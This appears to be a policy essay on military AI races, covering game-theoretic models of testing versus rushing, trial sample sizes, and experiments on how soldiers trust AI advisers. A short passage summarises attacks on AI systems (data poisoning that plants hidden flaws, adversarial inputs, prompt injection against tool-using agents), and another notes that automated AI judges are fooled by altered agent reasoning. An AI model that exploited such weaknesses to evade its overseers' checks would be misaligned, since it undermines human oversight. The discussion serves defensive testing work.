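In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, and the first wins with probability exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If two states are equally capable but one cuts its safety by an extra 0.1, that state wins about 52.5 per cent of the time when *m* = 1 and 73 per cent when *m* = 10. Cutting safety is therefore much more tempting in a decisive race, and in the model higher decisiveness makes most races more dangerous.

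In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more confident that a bomb was possible. US spending on it reached 0.4 per cent of national output by 1944, and the Americans went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The history of carriers and tanks suggests that a few months' lead in military AI technology alone is not very decisive, which would weaken the case for skipping tests.

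Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When capabilities are known, a weak state doesn't gamble in a race it can't win, but two closely matched rivals also know how close they are.

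The modellers illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, presumably hoping that the Americans would give up. But he did not prove it, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. The case shows that a false belief about a rival can drive a build-up. It is weak evidence about testing, because the modellers do not show that the Americans skipped safety checks on the missiles. They also chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

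Two further results fit military AI better than the original model does. Both sides in a military rivalry will field systems, so the loser of the race can cause accidents too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues include the loser's precautions in the model, both states take less care, because each now gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the side that is behind is not very capable, that side does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. American planners who fear that a trailing China will field unsafe AI are therefore assuming that China is both fairly capable and very hostile.

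### A worked example

A simpler game, with numbers invented for illustration, can show what kind of standard each situation calls for. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to test a new system before fielding it. A tested system works with probability 0.9 and an untested one with probability *r*. If both states make the same choice, each has a 0.5 chance of being first. If only one skips testing, it has a 0.7 chance of being first and its rival has a 0.3 chance. A state's payoff is its chance of being first with a system that works. So if both states test, each gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and a state that tests while its rival does not gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. In each cell of the tables, A's payoff comes first.

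If an untested system works 60 per cent of the time (*r* = 0.6), the payoffs are:

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.27, 0.42 |
| **A rushes** | 0.42, 0.27 | 0.30, 0.30 |

Here each state does best by copying the other. Rushing yields 0.42 rather than 0.45 if the rival tests, and testing yields 0.27 rather than 0.30 if the rival rushes. Both outcomes are stable, but both states prefer the one in which they test. Each therefore needs reassurance that the other will test. A published standard and some evidence that a state follows it could be enough, because a state that expects its rival to test has no reason to rush. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this kind of game a trust dilemma and argue that the race between states to build superintelligence is one.

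If an untested system works 70 per cent of the time (*r* = 0.7), haste becomes more attractive:

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.27, 0.49 |
| **A rushes** | 0.49, 0.27 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Each state now does better by rushing, whatever the other does, but if both rush, each gets 0.35 instead of the 0.45 it would get if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and publishing a standard does not solve it, because each state would prefer to rush while the other follows the standard. The standard has to be enforced. A penalty worth more than 0.04 would keep two testing states from cheating, and one worth more than 0.08 would make testing the better choice even against a rival that rushes. Enforcement also requires a way to detect cheating. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that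 nuclear inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, and that AI has no comparable physical test.

If an untested system works only half the time (*r* = 0.5), rivalry no longer discourages testing:

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.27, 0.35 |
| **A rushes** | 0.35, 0.27 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Each state does better by testing, whatever the other does, so the two don't need an agreement to test. A state might still need a domestic testing standard, because the people who run its programmes may gain from rushing when the state does not, as the manager of the V-22 Osprey did when a funding deadline approached.

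The boundaries between these situations are close together. Testing is always the better choice when *r* is below 0.54, and rushing always is when *r* is above about 0.64. Much of the published disagreement over the AI race is about which side of such boundaries the world is on. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries choosing between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. When both think the gain from being first exceeds the risk, both accelerate. When they think the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this view because a prisoner's dilemma, by definition, requires racing to be the better choice whatever the rival does.

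*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds unequal rivals. Two states each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race, and racing is assumed to carry a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Depending on how harmful losing control would be, both pause, both race, or both would pause if they trusted each other, much as in the three tables. The paper also finds an outcome that a game between equals can't produce, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A standard that only the leading state follows would be most vulnerable in that case. These models describe a catastrophe that harms everyone. But when a military's targeting software fails, most of the harm may fall on that military and on the people it wrongly strikes, so a state has more reason to test for its own sake.

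### How talk of a race can help to create one

When *r* = 0.6, a state does better by testing if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to test, and better by rushing otherwise. A speech, a leaked plan or a newspaper story that lowers its estimate of that chance from 60 to 40 per cent would change its best choice, even if the technology stayed the same. The rival may then see the state rushing and conclude that it must rush too, which would make the belief in a race true.

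Scharre made the argument without a formal model, in an article that CNAS (2019) summarised: countries have less to fear from falling behind than from believing they are in a race, because that belief leads all of them to rush unsafe AI into the field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this argument to current policy. They cite a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence, and President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI "wins". They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American policy might provoke it to start.

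Those who warn about race talk rely on evidence about superintelligence, and the PLA's conduct looks different. The PLA has requested AI tools with deadlines of three to six months, which shows that parts of it are already in a hurry, whatever the reason. They also seldom mention that race talk doesn't always matter. In the worked example, it makes no difference when *r* is 0.5 or 0.7, because each state's best choice is the same whatever it believes about the other. The warnings matter most if an untested system is a real gamble but still good enough to be worth using against a hasty rival.

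An experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond more to their rival than to the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

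The researchers had expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In a further analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. If the patterns hold for officials, showing a commander that the rival tests its systems may encourage testing more than explaining how often an untested system fails.

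### Two arguments that haste harms the hasty

The formal models are mostly about how a race affects everyone. Two writers argue, without using equations, that haste is a mistake even for a state that cares only about its own security.

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, accepts that the United States has good reasons to seek better technology than its enemies. But he argues that superiority is not the same as security. Superiority is usually justified as a way to deter attack, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. He expects new systems that are complex, opaque and linked to one another to lead to accidents, sabotage and unintended effects. Rivals will soon copy these systems, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety, so an American advance also increases the number of dangerous systems in other hands. A pathogen, computer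 virus or AI system that escapes a rival's control could also harm Americans.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team's capability is fixed from the start, whereas Danzig argues that the leader's own progress helps to create the risky follower. He also thinks the usual safeguard, keeping a person in control of each decision, is of little and declining value. He recommends designing systems to fail less badly, planning for accidents, and helping opponents control their own technology. He warns that adding such controls after a military has come to depend on a system is exceedingly costly. His argument therefore supports testing early. But he draws his lessons from nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks and admits that nobody can reliably estimate the risks, so a programme manager can't use his argument to judge whether six more months of trials are worth the delay.

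*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper by the law professor Abiri, argues against what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Hegseth's claim that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment comes close to this belief. Abiri argues that the belief is correct only if a country's lead in AI lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and faster development leaves the country safer overall.

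Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is good evidence that a lead in models is short-lived, but not that a lead in using them is. On the effects of regulation, Abiri relies heavily on environmental law, where research has found that regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and that well-designed rules can prompt innovation. That evidence is weaker for military testing, because a carmaker that meets a strict emissions rule can sell a cleaner car, while an army waiting for a range to test its software gains nothing until the trial produces useful findings.

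The third condition matters most to Abiri, who argues that deregulation makes disinformation, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely, and that all countries become more vulnerable when each rushes ahead. These dangers come mainly from civilian AI and affect everyone. The case for testing a drone or a targeting tool depends more on whether it works for the force that uses it, which was the question in the worked example.

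### Repetition, secrecy, partial failure and trust

In the worked example, as in most of these models, each side chooses once. Military AI involves many decisions over many years, so each state can punish the other for rushing. Suppose the two states repeat the game with *r* = 0.7, which is a prisoner's dilemma, and each tests until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. The state that rushes first gains 0.04 in that round and loses 0.10 in every later one. Testing is then stable without an outside enforcer if each state values the next round at least 29 per cent as much as the present one.

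Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a state can hide its haste for two rounds, it must value each round at least 53 per cent as much as the one before for restraint to last, and 66 per cent if it can hide for three. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a much richer model, in which two firms can change their speed of development at any moment while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with that firm's distance above it. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and either outcome can last when the risk is in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can build up capability for some time before its rival sees it.

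Fudenberg and Koh also find that the firms hold back under a wider range of conditions when safety progresses faster, though a race always remains possible. They built the model for companies but think it might apply to the United States and China. If so, better testing methods could help the two states hold back by shortening the time each must wait.

The worked example also treats failure as total and gives nothing to a state whose system arrives second, even if the first system fails. In practice, the second state could then benefit. If it gets the full benefit when the first system fails and its own works, testing is better at *r* = 0.6 whatever the rival does. At *r* = 0.7, rushing is still better against a rival that tests (0.511 against 0.495), but testing is slightly better against a rival that rushes (0.459 against 0.455). This is because a state with a working system can gain when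 its rival's rushed system fails. Many failures are also partial, as Maven's were in Somalia, and the choice between testing and rushing leaves out the limited trials that let a force learn from such failures.

The models do not account for soldiers refusing to use the systems their commanders give them. Suppose units use a tested system 90 per cent of the time and an untested one 80 per cent, again with *r* = 0.7. The chance that a system both works and is in use is then 0.81 with testing and 0.56 without. Two states that both test get 0.405 each, while one that switches to rushing gets 0.392, so neither has a reason to switch. The ten-point difference in use turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of reassurance. If soldiers used untested systems as readily as tested ones, the dilemma would remain.

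All these results depend on *r*, which a military can't know until somebody tests the system. A state deciding whether to skip trials therefore has to guess *r*, and in the worked example a guess that is wrong by a tenth can change the answer.

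## What tests can show about an AI system, and how long they take

Trials can estimate how likely a system is to work, the unknown in the worked example, but only under the conditions tested. Because AI systems are brittle, a good result in one place or month may not predict performance in another.

### Why AI systems are brittle

A machine-learning model derives its behaviour from patterns in its training examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and some of those patterns may have nothing to do with the task. If every tank in the training images stands on sand, for example, the model may come to rely partly on the sand. It will then score well on new desert images and badly on forest images, and its overall accuracy on the desert images will not reveal the problem.

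An enemy can exploit this weakness. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) summarises a list of attacks drawn up by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Attackers can poison training data so that a model learns a hidden flaw, or design an input that causes a finished model to make a mistake. They can also hide instructions in text that a language model will read, which is called prompt injection. Agents, which are models that plan their own steps and use software tools, are particularly at risk because they fetch much of that text themselves. The institute concluded in 2025 that the attacks were more numerous and more powerful than the available defences.

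Systems that work well alone can also fail together. Pilots coordinate through training, conversation and intuition, but developers must program coordination into autonomous systems in advance, even when the systems come from different companies (CNAS, 2025). *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system in which separate agents handle supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each agent's plan is sound on its own, but the three plans assume different positions and timings for the same forces, so they conflict. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the conflict.

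Updates can also cause failures, since a new version can correct one error and introduce others. An agent with a memory can change even without an update. Richard and colleagues give the example of a system that tracks shipping from one watch to the next and stores its own inferences alongside what its sensors observed. The officer who takes over can't tell which is which. The system now behaves differently from the one the testers examined, but its version number is the same, so nobody orders a new test.

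### Laboratory evidence

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places and discarded scenarios that models appeared to have memorised. Each model had to recommend a course of action. Three language models then scored the recommendation from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. The tests took place in January and February 2026. The scores below are for a leading commercial model, a large open one and a small one that can run on a laptop.

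| Scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country or desert (18) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Cities (28) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Fairly even forces (32) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Forces more unequal than 3 to 1 (71) | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

All nine models did worse in cities than in open country. Terrain may not be the only cause, because the urban battles could also have been more unequal, and Li and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

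The researchers had more control when they altered the information in each scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with every sentence in place, 0.82 with 20 per cent of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40 per cent missing and only 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Contradictions did more damage than omissions, and the score fell to 0.48 when conflicting reports from apparently credible sources replaced 40 per cent of the tactical information. The models tended to follow one report and ignore the other, and when they lacked information they often just compared troop numbers instead of requesting more information. Human officers would probably also do worse with most of a briefing missing, but the study has no human scores for comparison. The decline was uneven, so a tester who stopped at 40 per cent missing would have had little warning of the drop at 60 per cent.

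The researchers also compressed the three small models by storing their parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory. Llama-3.2-3B complied with the laws of war in 31 per cent of the decisions where they applied before compression and 7.5 per cent after it. Its decision score fell from 0.17 to 0.10, although nobody had retrained it. This result suggests that the compressed version of a model needs its own test, even though engineers may regard compression as a routine part of installing a model on a vehicle or a drone.

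The scoring is the weakest part of the experiment, because the three models that acted as judges were also among the nine under test. Li and colleagues compared several models' legal verdicts with those of human experts in 27 scenarios. The models agreed with the experts 89 per cent of the time on average when given a checklist written by specialists in military law, and 71 per cent without it. This comparison supports the legal scores more than the tactical ones.

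Reliability also depends heavily on the task. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite HalluLens, a 2025 test of how often language models make things up. Leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, and invented details about things that do not exist up to 94 per cent of the time. Those rates are out of date, but the wide range is a reason not to assume that a model that summarises reports well also recalls facts reliably.

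### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with the same probability, *ε*, in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *N* trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. If no trial fails, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate above the one at which this chance is 5 per cent. As *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) explains, that rate is close to 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure increases the number of trials needed to rule out the same rates by more than half.

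| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails | Trials if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Small trials show much less than they seem to. A system that completes ten trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

Requiring a perfect run also rejects many good systems that soldiers could have used. A system that fails once in 200 uses has half the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 100, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To give it an 80 per cent chance of passing, with the same protection against bad systems, testers would have to allow up to 12 failures in about 1,950 trials, which would take more than six times as long.

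Even a very low error rate can produce frequent errors when a system is used heavily in war. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US forces used Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. At that pace, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about one wrong target a day, and testers would need almost 3,000 trials without an error to show that the rate was no higher than that.

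The calculations also assume that the trials are independent. If a drone takes ten pictures of the same truck on one flight, its recognition software will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong. Suppose testers collect 300 pictures from 30 such flights, and the correlation between results from the same flight is 0.5. The standard correction for grouped data treats the 300 pictures as about 55 independent trials. If the software gets all 300 right, the testers can rule out a failure rate above roughly 5 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that 300 independent trials would allow. The problem is worse for AI agents, because each step they take depends on the one before and their memories can carry over from one trial to the next.

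The rule of three doesn't account for enemy deception. It puts an upper bound on the average failure rate in the conditions that the testers sampled, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which the system performs worst. Three thousand trials without a failure don't show how the system will respond to decoys if none of the trials included them.

### More conditions and newer models

A force may need to know how a system performs in each setting, not just on average. Suppose the system must work in four kinds of terrain, with three kinds of sensor, and with or without jamming. That makes 24 combinations. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100 in each of them takes 24 × 299 = 7,176 trials without a failure. At ten live trials a day, a test range would need almost two years.

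If the testers spread 300 trials across all 24 combinations instead, each combination gets 12 or 13. A system that fails one time in ten when jammed over forest has a 28 per cent chance of passing 12 out of 12 trials there. Testers can reduce the number of combinations they test from 24 to 12 and still include every pair of conditions at least once. This finds faults efficiently, but it does not establish a failure rate for each setting. Statistical models can also estimate results in one setting from results in similar ones, but the estimates are poor if performance suddenly collapses, as it did in *WARBENCH* when more than 40 per cent of the information was missing.

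A system's overall failure rate also depends on the mix of conditions in which it is tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes weighting the results by how often each condition will occur in use. If a system fails in 1 per cent of trials by day and 5 per cent by night, and testers run equal numbers of each, its overall failure rate is 3 per cent. For a unit that does 90 per cent of its work at night, the rate is 4.6 per cent. This correction requires no extra trials, but somebody has to predict the mix, and an enemy who learns that the system is weaker at night will try to make the unit use it at night more often.

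At ten live trials a day, 299 trials take 30 days. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule, the next model could arrive just as testers finished with the last one, even if nothing went wrong and they covered only one combination of conditions. They therefore cannot run enough live trials on every new model when a system needs a low failure rate. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research organisation's chief AI scientist, said that testing and risk assessment usually take significantly longer than the timescales of four Pentagon contracts for frontier AI.

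Security approvals also delay adoption. Courtney finds that these approvals, which are on Hegseth's list of blockers, routinely take three to six months in all three services examined. An Army model approved for office networks needs a separate assessment before troops can use it in the field. Cutting a month of trials would save little time if security approval then took five months.

### Ways to shorten testing

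A simulator can run thousands of sorties in the time a test range needs for a few, including some too dangerous to fly for real. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that live testing in every combat scenario is not feasible and supports simulation, provided that testers keep comparing its predictions with physical trials. Without that comparison, 3,000 simulated sorties without a failure show only how the system behaves in the simulator.

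Tests in a simulator may not show whether pilots will let an AI system fly a real aircraft. In a dogfighting programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, software easily beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put the software in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off. Wallin recounted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the pilots kept switching it off because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers.

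Automated test suites save even more time because they can test a new model on thousands of questions within hours. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to automate as much as they can. Automation suits narrow models, but a person or another model has to judge a proposed plan, and automated judges are easy to fool. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, increased the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They would use such judges to explore a system's behaviour and pick out cases for human review, but not to certify the system.

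Testers can also reuse evidence from an earlier version. They might count each trial of the old model as a fifth of a trial of the new one. A thousand clean trials of the old model would then count as 200, and about 100 more clean trials of the new model would rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100. But nobody can calculate the right fraction without testing both models. The compression experiment suggests that the fraction can be close to zero even when the training has not changed. Testers would have even less reason to reuse evidence if the two models came from different companies.

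Sharing evidence between the armed services looks like an easier gain. Courtney describes an AI model that the Air Force has certified to predict faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start again, with no obligation even to read the Air Force's results. The services have no common rule on sample sizes or acceptable methods. A shared standard would speed up adoption here by letting one service accept another's trials and add only those its own conditions require.

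Another way to save time is to demand less proof where failure does less harm. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* tolerates a 10 per cent failure rate for low-stakes actions such as reading files, which takes 29 trials without a failure to establish. Courtney proposes a 72-hour automated check for chatbots and office tools, a 15-day review when one service adopts another's mission-support software, and the full process for weapons and targeting. Wallin also worries that the Pentagon slows progress by testing personnel software by the same criteria as weapons. The middle category is the difficult one because it includes aids for intelligence analysis. An analyst's summary can become the basis for a strike, so software that passed only the shorter review may influence targeting decisions, which call for the full process.

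Staged release gives a system to a few units first and treats their work as the trial. Twenty analysts who each check ten outputs a day would produce 3,000 checked results in 15 days, within the 30-day limit. But these results come from the same people in the same place, often in peacetime, and include only the errors the analysts notice. They also measure the system under supervision, and *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that an operator deciding whether to remove the supervisor needs to know the failure rate without one.

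Monitoring continues this process after general release, and is the only method that can reveal changes in the enemy's behaviour as they happen. But it can detect a problem only after the system has made errors. If a system's error rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, a good chance of detecting the change requires roughly 800 checked outputs, about 16 of which will be wrong. Those errors may be acceptable in image labels that an analyst reviews, but not in strikes. Someone also has to establish the right answer for each checked output, which in targeting may take weeks or prove impossible. Richard and colleagues add that existing tools mostly detect changes in incoming data, and are less developed for detecting changes in an agent's behaviour.

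Some claims about a system can be verified with few trials or none. For example, ordinary software can block any strike order that a commander hasn't authorised, and engineers can check that software directly. Richard and colleagues recommend such constraints for the most consequential actions, along with a precise statement of the role and conditions in which people may use the agent. These constraints can't ensure that the agent recommends the right target.

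### Proposals for continuous testing

All these methods work better if testing is continuous. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the armed forces to test continuously during development, deployment and maintenance, and the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) repeated the recommendation to the Air Force. Faster updates have since made it more urgent. At the launch of Wallin's report, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI office, said that updates might come within hours or days. He suggested that in wartime a qualified tester in each unit might check them, since there would be no time to send each one back to a central facility.

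Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) focuses on the people and tools that continuous testing needs. It recommends that operators work alongside developers from the start, when faults are cheapest to fix, and that programme offices keep revising their measures of performance with testers and users. The Pentagon should supply common, validated simulation tools so that each programme does not have to build its own. Contracts should require companies to disclose which parts of a product use AI that is hard to test, because testers may otherwise not know it is there. Much of this would speed up testing without lowering the standard of proof, but one wrong assumption about Chinese jamming in a shared simulator would affect every programme that used it.

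The Federation of American Scientists memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* emphasizes benchmarks more, meaning fixed sets of tasks and measures for comparing models. It proposes that companies run them before the Pentagon awards a contract, and that the Pentagon repeat them after deployment to catch any decline in performance. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would keep the results in a central repository and have its own experts attack each model before release. Other benchmarks would cover particular regions and the combined performance of people and software. According to the memo, there is no consensus on how often to retest.

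It would pay for this by adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, although it also says that benchmarking one advanced model can cost millions. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every three months, and testing a model cost just $1 million, testing them all would cost $32 million a year. That is more than the entire $20 million budget, so continuous testing would have to be selective.

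A more basic objection is that benchmarks reveal little about combat. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average accuracy on a benchmark measures what a system can do, whereas reliability means doing it dependably over a stated period and in stated conditions. *WARBENCH* has this limitation even though it uses real wars, because the models it tests answer written prompts and no opponent reacts to their decisions. Li and colleagues say it does not measure full military competence. The federation's answer is to build benchmarks around particular missions and contested conditions, but this relies on simulation and on guesses about what the enemy will do.

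The objection is much stronger against good scores than against bad ones. If a model ignores the laws of war in a written exercise, there is no reason to expect it to do better in combat, so even an imperfect benchmark can screen out the worst candidates within days of a release. But it can't justify wide use of the rest. To allow wide use, Richard and colleagues would set conditions under which test evidence expires and make a named authority responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A unit could then start using a system on limited evidence, but its permission would lapse unless new results supported it. This would work only if commanders were willing to switch off a tool they had come to depend on, possibly during a war.

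## Experiments and surveys on whether soldiers trust AI

Operators in Somalia disconnected Maven themselves, even though commanders may be reluctant to switch off a tool that their units depend on. Cases like this are the basis for the claim that testing speeds adoption by giving soldiers a reason to trust a system. Since 2022 researchers have tested parts of this claim in experiments and surveys of civilians, cadets, senior officers and Israeli military personnel. The results give some support to the idea that people rely more on a system after hearing that it has been tested extensively, but less to the idea that distrust keeps a system out of service.

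### How misplaced trust wastes an advantage

Suppose an analyst working alone identifies vehicles correctly 70 per cent of the time in any weather. An AI aid is right 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 50 per cent of the time in fog, and half the work is in fog. An analyst who ignores the aid stays at 70 per cent. One who accepts all its answers is also right 70 per cent of the time, the average of the aid's accuracy in the two conditions. An analyst who follows the aid in clear weather and ignores it in fog reaches 80 per cent.

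In this example, an analyst who trusts the aid too little or too much gains nothing from it. An analyst with calibrated trust gets the full benefit, but calibrating that trust requires separate test results for clear weather and fog, which would show when to use the aid. Its overall accuracy of 70 per cent would suggest that it is no better than working alone.

Military crews have killed people both by trusting automated systems too little and by trusting them too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. In 2003, Patriot missile crews, who relied heavily on automated settings, hit friendly aircraft.

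### An aircraft-identification experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question, with about 9,000 adults in the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They first completed five practice rounds with no time limit and feedback on whether they were right. They then completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer.

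After each answer, a supposed team member usually recommended an identification, and the participant could keep the original answer or switch. In a few rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether its advice was correct, and whether participants were told that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the conditions or was still going through it.

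Participants who received advice switched 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the statement about extensive testing raised the rate by 1.7 percentage points, after allowing for differences such as age and education. The effect was almost the same for a human adviser. A harder round raised switching on AI advice by 3.5 points, about twice the effect of the statement about testing.

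The statement also had little effect on participants with below-average trust in AI, whom a military would most need to persuade, and much more effect on those with above-average trust. People who had got every practice round right switched about 20 per cent of the time for an extensively tested AI and 16 per cent for one still in testing, while those who had done badly in practice made little distinction between the two. A certificate may therefore do more to guide competent users who are already open to AI than to win over sceptics.

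In the experiment, people relied more on the adviser described as tested, although it was no more accurate than the other. The researchers had decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, independently of the description. Outside the experiment, relying more on a tested system would often be sensible, because a system that has passed demanding trials should be more reliable than one that hasn't. But the result also means that a military could increase reliance on a system as much by announcing weak tests as by running good ones.

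Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on experience with AI, which they measured with an index combining participants' knowledge of AI, their exposure to news and conversation about it, and their use of it. The predicted chance that a participant would switch answers on an AI's advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this reading, novices are wary of AI, people with some experience trust it too readily, and experts know when to check it.

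The curve fits that account but doesn't prove it, since a switch could be right or wrong. Better evidence is that, among participants who had done poorly in practice, the accuracy with which they used the advice rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. But only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so there is little data at the top of the scale.

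### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who had been to university and were no older than 25. The statement about testing made almost no difference to these young civilians, but the cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. The cadets cared much less about whether the adviser was human. This is the most direct evidence that future officers pay attention to testing.

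The paper gives the cadets' switching rates as 8.5 per cent for tested advisers and 4.6 per cent for the others. These rates can't be right, because the paper's summary table shows cadets switching in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice. The figures are probably the switches in each condition as a share of all rounds, which would make the true rates somewhat under 20 per cent and about 10 per cent. The ratio between them hardly changes, since cadets met the two kinds of adviser equally often.

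The cadets were also less prone to automation bias. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft for themselves, they switched to an AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. The estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent for only the rounds when the AI was wrong, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap but say they can't prove it. The civilians took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were studying at a selective academy.

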